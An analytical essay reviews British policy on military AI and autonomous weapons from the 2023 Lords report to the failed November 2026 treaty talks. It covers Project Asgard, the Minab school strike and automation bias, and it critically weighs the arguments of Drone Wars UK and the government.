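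A new treaty would contain both bans and make it a war crime to use a weapon that is not under human control. The British government held that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covered autonomous weapons. Burt replied that the law's drafters could not have foreseen them, and that powerful states stretch the law by breaking it and then justifying what they did, citing targeted killing by drone as an example. He counted 87 states that supported a binding instrument, 11 that opposed one and 36 that had not declared a position.

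At one of the hearings, Lord Houghton, a former Chief of the Defence Staff, raised the hardest question for this position when he asked why anyone should prohibit an autonomous weapon that tests had shown to be understandable and to carry an acceptable risk of breaking the law. Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office called that "a big if", because it was unclear how any test could reproduce a war zone with civilians in it. He added that a human would still have to answer for any civilian deaths. Drone Wars UK thought the question loaded, but the question separates two objections that campaigners often treat as one. Ovink's doubts about testing could weaken as the evidence improves, but Burt's main objection would remain, because he holds that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

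Burt also objected to the MoD's safety standard. The ministry planned to reduce the risks of AI until they were "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard that British regulators apply to industrial hazards. Broadly, it requires precautions unless their cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Burt argued that AI was too new for this standard and that the MoD should begin with stricter precautions, then relax them as confidence in the systems grew. The objection is reasonable, because it is hard to weigh a precaution against a risk that nobody can yet estimate. But he did not specify the stricter standard or what evidence would justify relaxing it.

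Finally, he proposed five measures for Britain itself:

- an Artificial Intelligence Act that bans the most harmful uses, with no exemption for the military
- a regulator independent of government, with powers over the MoD
- a commitment to keep British weapons under meaningful human control and to support a treaty requiring it
- tighter export controls, including a ban on arms sales to governments with poor human rights records
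- a "digital Hippocratic oath" for computer scientists

Burt expected the government to dislike all of them. The European Union's AI Act, which he cited as a precedent, exempts military systems.

### The Lords report and the government's reply

The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. According to Drone Wars UK, its members came "entirely from the core" of Britain's political and military establishment. They did not propose Burt's ban on weapons that target people, his independent regulator or his oath, but they agreed with him on several points that the Ministry of Defence had resisted. They also found that the ministry's promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had not "lived up to reality". Drone Wars UK predicted that the government would find it difficult to sidestep such a respectable committee, but the ministry's *The Government Response to the Report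 by the House of Lords*, published in February 2024, avoided much of the report.

The government refused to adopt a definition. The committee had proposed to call a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. The government objected that this would include systems whose operators never used their autonomous functions. It also wrote that campaigners treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* mocks this as a claim that a definition would make Britain more vulnerable to Russian attack. The government actually argued that hostile states would use a treaty to constrain Britain and then ignore it themselves. That is a serious concern about a treaty,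 but a poor reason for the government not to say what its own policy covers.

The government agreed with the committee on the principle of human control but kept discretion over how to apply it. The committee wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, especially over the selection and attack of targets. The government committed itself to "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, but said it would achieve this through "context-appropriate human involvement", which includes decisions made during design, testing and training. The commitment does not require a person to approve each attack, whereas Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive. The government also said more autonomy might be appropriate in some cases, such as high-speed air defence. Speed is a good reason to automate a defence against missiles, but Bode and Watts identified it as one of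 the causes of the loss of human control.

The committee had less success with its call for the "swift agreement of an effective international instrument". The government answered that existing law was enough and that talks should stay with the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. The committee had found it "surprising" that the government insisted on this forum, since the group had produced no substantive results in the previous year. But Britain had co-sponsored draft articles in March 2023 against autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot comply with the law, and it later accepted a mandate for the group to draft "elements of an instrument" by 2025, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. This was fairly close in substance to the position of the committee, which also wanted to prohibit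 weapons that could not comply with existing law. The government rejected the new prohibitions that Burt wanted.

In November 2023 Britain also voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the urgent need to address autonomous weapons. Drone Wars UK suggested that pressure from the Lords may have influenced the vote. The Lords inquiry might have done so, but its report had not yet come out.

The committee did best on transparency, asking the MoD to publish the membership, terms of reference and minutes of its AI ethics panel, which the ministry had previously refused to do. Drone Wars UK had already obtained some of the papers through an FoI request, and they showed that independent members of the panel had also asked for more openness. One member, Mariarosaria Taddeo, told the Lords that in meetings of an hour and a half the panel "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. The government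 agreed to the request, and documents such as the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) are now public.

The Ministry of Defence (MoD) made no firm commitment to publish annual spending on AI, arguing that AI is usually one component of a larger system and hard to cost separately. An earlier FoI answer suggests that the difficulty was real, though it also reflects poorly on the ministry. In 2022 the MoD had announced that it had more than 200 AI research programmes. When Drone Wars UK asked for the list, the ministry gave 73 names, withheld some others, and admitted that no list of 200 had ever existed. It had extrapolated the figure from about 140 projects it had counted in 2019.

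### What the 2024 guidance added

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), which sets out detailed rules for its staff. Drone Wars UK had long asked for such guidance and complained that it was coming "at a snail's pace". The rules apply to nearly all defence AI, from personnel software to autonomous vehicles. Staff must take legal advice at the start of a project and establish who is responsible for the system. They should also identify other sources of information when an AI advises an operator, which could reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough.

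The MoD declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, reasoning that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepted that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thought it "much more likely" that developers could make a given concept acceptable by following the rules. This is the clearest point of disagreement with Burt, whose first ban depends entirely on what a weapon does. His proposal would rule out an armed sentry robot regardless of testing, whereas the MoD's rules would let its developers try to show that people controlled it well enough.

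The guidance also describes what an autonomous system is, nine months after the government refused to define an autonomous weapon. Much of the wording comes from the 2017 doctrine, which the ministry had withdrawn, as Watts noted in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. But a system now only has to act on high-level goals that people set, a much lower bar than the doctrine's requirement that it understand "higher-level intent". The description covers all autonomous systems and applies only within the guidance, so it does not formally contradict the refusal. It does suggest that the government refused because of the possible treaty, not because autonomous weapons are hard to describe.

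It is uncertain how much the rules will restrain anyone. In a covering note the MoD called them an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Projects that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. By late 2025 each major part of the ministry had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These officers work inside the organisations they oversee, whereas Burt had asked for an outside regulator because he considered the MoD's internal regulators less transparent and less demanding than civilian ones.

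### The case for moving faster

In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, in which MPs criticised the MoD for adopting AI too slowly. They pointed to the war in Ukraine, where both armies were already using AI, and to a gap between the MoD's ambitious language and its practice. They thought the ministry still treated AI as a novelty and had poor data and digital infrastructure, too few specialists, and a procurement system that suited large arms companies better than small technology firms.

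The MPs examined whether Britain could build and use military AI, and their report does not answer Burt's question about which weapons Britain should forgo. Much of what they wanted has nothing to do with autonomous weapons, but some of it would also serve Burt's aims. A ministry without good data or enough specialists will struggle to test a targeting system properly, or to notice when a supplier has not done so. The danger is that the ministry will speed up buying before it can test what it buys.

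The two sides disagree most directly about the argument from competition. Burt had told the Lords that "if we don't do this, then others will" can justify any new weapon, and that the government had not seriously considered alternatives such as arms control. He is right that the argument has no natural stopping point, but his answer to the fear behind it was weak. He wrote that there was little information about Russian and Chinese plans for military AI, and no reason to expect Western weapons to be less harmful. Neither point would reassure a minister who has to prepare for a Russian attack. Russia was also among the 11 states that Burt listed as opposing a treaty.

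## AI targeting and British rearmament, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the British government published its Strategic Defence Review, a plan for rebuilding the armed forces. According to the Atlas Institute (2025), the review recommended "a shift towards greater use of autonomy and Artificial Intelligence" in the conventional forces. The government had already promised to raise military spending to 2.5 per cent of GDP by 2027. In *Lucky Dip*, an autumn 2025 post for Drone Wars UK, Cole put current spending at £60.2 billion a year and noted that the promised increase of about £6 billion roughly matched a cut in overseas aid.

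Cole had published his reply a few days before the review came out, when politicians were already promoting its main ideas. In Drone Wars UK's *The Strategic Defence Review and Drone Warfare* (2025), he asked whether the war in Ukraine shows that drones are the future, whether new technology will perform as promised, whether it will keep Britain safe, and whether autonomous weapons are inevitable. He also asked about oversight, and repeated his complaint that the MoD had stopped answering FoI requests about its drones.

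### Ukraine, reliability and the spread of drones

Cole accepted that drones were causing heavy casualties in Ukraine but doubted that they were having any strategic impact. Large armed drones such as Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 had almost vanished from the battlefield because they are easy to shoot down. Small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera had become important, but jamming brought down thousands of them. He is persuasive about large drones, which is awkward for the MoD because its new Protector is a large drone. But strategic impact is a demanding test, since an army may badly need a weapon that does not decide the war.

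Jamming also gives armies a reason to automate, because a drone that can find its target without a radio link is much harder to stop. In July 2026, Ukraine reported an AI-guided Russian drone for the first time, saying it had hit a propane tank at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. Such weapons still seem to be uncommon. Activists said in November that drones had struck targets independently in a few conflicts but had not been widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

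Cole illustrated AI's unreliability with chatbots, which anyone can catch making serious mistakes. He predicted that people would have to check military AI so thoroughly that it would save almost no money or staff. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, supports his point about mistakes. Maven, the main American targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Because the technology changes so fast, these figures are weak evidence of how well the version in use in 2026 performs.

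The prediction about savings looks wrong, at least for time, though Cole had assumed that the military would do the checking. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in February 2026, ten times as many as they could have managed before they had it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS.

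Cole bases his argument about safety on how drones spread. Just over a decade earlier, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, and now many states and armed groups use them. He expected new British designs to spread in the same way and make attacks easier for everyone, which extends his older argument about the threshold for force. But much of the spread had little to do with Britain. Turkey built the TB2, and in September 2025 Cole reported that President Trump planned to get round an export control agreement, which would help the United States sell hundreds of armed drones to Gulf states. British restraint alone would not stop such sales, and Cole proposed that Britain work for international controls.

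### From sensor to weapon

In the month that Cole published the briefing, the British Army tested an AI targeting network called Project Asgard at a NATO exercise in Estonia. The MoD's stated aim for it is to "double the lethality" of the Army. In July 2025 the ministry showed Asgard to selected journalists and companies, and Cole pieced together how it works from their reports in a post for Drone Wars UK:

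1. A sensor picks up a possible target. The sensor can be a drone, a radar or a soldier's own eyes.
2. Lattice, software from the American company Anduril, carries the information across a network that links the units.
3. Altra, software from the German company Helsing, identifies the target. AI tools rank it against others and suggest a weapon.
4. The target passes to a system called PRIISM for legal review, an estimate of collateral damage and a match between weapon and target.
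5. A person approves the strike, and the weapon attacks. In Estonia the Army used Helsing's HX-2 and the British-made DART 250, which are drones that destroy themselves when they hit. The DART can fly 250 kilometres.

General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said the process used to take hours or even days and now took "seconds or minutes".

Asgard is part of the Digital Targeting Web, a larger programme meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired officer who co-wrote the Strategic Defence Review, described it to the Commons Defence Committee in July 2026. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, an unsigned article about an American strike on an Iranian school, quotes his evidence. Satellites, aircraft, phones, ships and databases would feed a secure cloud that AI manages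 and "clever people" supervise. Commanders would use it to understand a battle, rank targets and assign each to a weapon, such as a missile or a cyber-attack. Barrons said nobody could manage that much information without AI.

### The human in the loop

Cole objects that such speed reduces people to "merely rubber-stamping the output of the machine". He also thinks a system that can find tanks on an open plain during an exercise may fail in a city, where most wars now take place.

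At the time of the July briefing, a person had to approve each Asgard attack, but officials suggested that this could change. The i Paper reported that the system could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule out allowing this if ethical and legal considerations changed. A year later the Financial Times ran the headline "UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval", which Drone Wars UK quotes. The headline says only that the military was considering such strikes, but the government's 2024 commitment to "context-appropriate human involvement" had left room for them.

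Having a human involved does not fully answer Cole's objection. Walker's "seconds or minutes" covers the whole process, so the person who approves the strike may have only part of that time. Consulting other sources of information, as the MoD's own guidance envisages, also takes time. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* makes the related point that AI is part of a "cognitive system of humans and machines" and is therefore much harder to control than a fleet of tanks.

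The legal review and the damage estimate probably matter more than the final approval. Cole does not say in his post whether people or software carry them out. A quick approval may be harmless if lawyers and analysts have done this work properly, but if software does it, the approving officer is relying on one program to check another.

### What Britain is buying

Drone Wars UK has published what it believes is the first list of MoD programmes that develop AI for warfare. It covers 26 programmes and gives the current state of each. Some concern weapons or targeting, such as Asgard and the drones that will accompany the RAF's planned Tempest fighter. Others are less directly involved in firing weapons. Spotter and Odyssey support Defence Intelligence, Castle uses AI for cyber warfare, and Tempest's pilots are to have an "Intelligent Virtual Assistant". The total therefore shows how widely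 the MoD is using AI, not how many potential killer robots it is developing. The ministry refused to give any details of three RAF programmes, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon.

The government set out the funding in the Defence Investment Plan, which it published in June 2026 after a long delay. Cole reviewed the plan that September in Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). By his account, it commits £298 billion over four years, including £5 billion for drones, more than £5 billion for military AI and £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web, which the government had priced at £1 billion a year earlier. Even if these sums do not overlap, they make up only about 4 per cent of the total.

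Cole also wrote that annual spending would rise from £54 billion in 2024 to £80 billion in 2029, "a 27% increase", but the increase between those figures is 48 per cent. The starting figure is also doubtful, since in the autumn he had given £60.2 billion for 2024/25, which would make the increase 33 per cent. The £54 billion may belong to the previous financial year. An increase of 27 per cent would fit a starting point of about £63 billion, so he may have combined figures from two different calculations. The £80 billion is consistent with his total, which averages £74.5 billion a year. The error does not help his case, because it makes the increase look smaller than his own figures imply.

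Drone Wars UK is also worried about how the MoD will spend the money. A new unit, Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Development), has £100 million to speed up AI adoption, and ministers gave it "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". The MoD has also replaced its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, whose minutes it had only recently agreed to publish, with an AI Expert Advisory Group. Drone Wars UK commented, "Experts apparently being preferred to ethics". The new name is a poor sign, but the group's membership and terms of reference would better show what has changed. The exemptions from financial controls need not weaken the legal review of weapons.

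### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) named 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Many news reports give a death toll of at least 175. Iranian state media first reported 168 deaths, and a local prosecutor reduced the number to 156 in April, so the Airwars count is probably the most reliable.

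The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. By June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. In July an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, but the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation.

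Most accounts agree that the targeting records were out of date. The school building had once belonged to the base. According to the Pentagon's preliminary findings, reported by Defense One (2026), a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the records still treated the building as military. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, which follows a New York Times report, gives the same explanation. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that colleagues missed the note and the military's computer systems did not share information.

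AI's part in the school strike is disputed. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, suggests targets and recommends weapons. US Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked whether AI had played a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sources told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). There is no public evidence that an AI picked out the school, and an outdated record could have led to the same strike without AI.

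The best evidence against Maven concerns how staff used it. More than six months after the strike, Bloomberg News published an investigation based partly on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry, which Drone Wars UK quotes at length. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent weeks or months matching sites to the library of potential targets. This time they did it in days and had to reassess more than a thousand. The officials said that some at Central Command "relied too much" on the AI in Maven, and that some expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence.

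Drone Wars UK calls this automation bias, and the label mostly fits. The staff who expected a warning made a slightly different mistake, because they assumed the record was sound when Maven had not flagged a problem. After the strike, Palantir, which makes Maven, added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An advocate of AI could fairly say that such a feature might have saved the school, whose painted walls and sports facilities were visible in satellite images.

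American policy required a human to select every target, and Palantir says the same of its software, so the safeguard that British officials cite for Asgard was in place at Minab. Minab is the strongest support so far for Cole's objection, but the evidence comes from anonymous officials who may want to spread the blame. Asgard was also built for a different task. The Army demonstrated it by finding military equipment in the field, whereas the Americans were working through a library of fixed sites. But Barrons included databases among the sources for the Digital Targeting Web, and MPs criticised the quality of the MoD's data in 2025.

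### Ten failures a day

Drone Wars UK concludes that militaries must resist the rush to use AI in war. It argues that if AI allows a military to strike 1,000 targets a day, "even a 1% 'failure rate'" could cause ten incidents with civilian casualties every day.

The multiplication is correct, but the 1 per cent is an illustration, not a measurement. The sum also counts every failure as harming civilians, although a missile may hit an empty building. It leaves out civilians killed in attacks on genuine military targets and treats the first day of a war as typical.

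It also lacks a comparison. If Maven increased the number of possible strikes tenfold, as CSIS states, the older methods would have allowed about 100 a day, or one failure a day at the same 1 per cent rate. AI would have to cut the failure rate to 0.1 per cent to keep the daily number at one. However, if a military would have struck the same 1,000 targets over ten days, the total is ten failures either way. Speed increases the total number of failures if it leads commanders to attack more targets or to check each one less carefully. Drone Wars UK expects more attacks, and the Bloomberg investigation is evidence of less careful checking.

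People made deadly targeting mistakes before Maven existed. Rebecca Crootof (2026), a legal scholar, recalls a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Measuring AI's effect would require failure rates with and without it for similar targets, which the United States may be unable to produce. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a military spokesperson as saying there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI. Unless militaries start to record when they use it, neither Drone Wars UK nor the companies selling these systems can show whether AI makes strikes more or less dangerous to civilians.

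### The case for speed

Those who want Britain to move faster are mostly thinking about a war with Russia. Armoured vehicles and missile launchers move, so an army that needs hours to approve a strike will often hit a place they have already left. Admiral Charles Cooper of US Central Command said AI helped his planners do hours or days of work in seconds, and Defense One explains that this lets American forces act before an enemy can react. The Strategic Defence Review also warned that Britain's competitors were unlikely to follow common ethical standards, as Matthew Croft, a postgraduate student, noted in an article for Drone Wars UK.

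Some supporters want to go much further. Shortly before he stepped down as Chief of the Defence Staff in September 2025, Admiral Sir Tony Radakin backed a call by a co-founder of Helsing for a "Manhattan Project" for military AI, costing around $90 billion. Helsing makes the targeting software and one of the drones that the Army tried in Estonia, so the co-founder has an obvious interest. Barrons was not promoting such a product in his evidence to MPs, and his complaint about the Investment Plan was that the government had promised too little money. In *The Drone Trap*, the journalist Mark Urban agreed with Barrons and dismissed the government's emphasis on drones as spin.

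The military argument for speed is strong for targets that move but much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years. The United States and Israel chose when to start their war, and although an attacker gains from hitting many sites at once, it can check them beforehand. Cole and his colleagues rarely draw this distinction. It would help their case, because an army would lose little of the speed that Walker and Barrons want if a person had to recheck fixed targets before each attack.

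### The treaty conference of November 2026

Cole thought autonomous weapons were not inevitable, and listed treaties, agreed norms and unilateral controls as ways to prevent them. The main test for a treaty came in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. By that September, more than 70 states supported using the expert group's draft elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

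The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. A clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened during the final night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three they had been removed. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status unsettled.

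Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he blames both Russia and the United States. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), diplomats quoted by The Guardian were less critical of the Americans and said they had looked for a compromise. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she accepted that others would view it less favourably. States have moved from drafting elements of an instrument, under the previous mandate, to drafting the instrument itself, and they have given themselves two more years.

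Britain did not join the 50 states that called in October for a mandate to negotiate. The Guardian listed it among the countries that resisted a new law at the conference and preferred a non-binding agreement. The list is open to some doubt because it also includes France and Germany, which had both signed the October call. But Britain's inclusion fits the government's long-standing view that existing law is enough, and Cole had reported the same opposition in July 2025. The government had also insisted to the Lords that talks should stay in the CCW, where Russia has a veto. Britain could still adopt unilateral controls, the only measure on Cole's list that doesn't need another state's consent.
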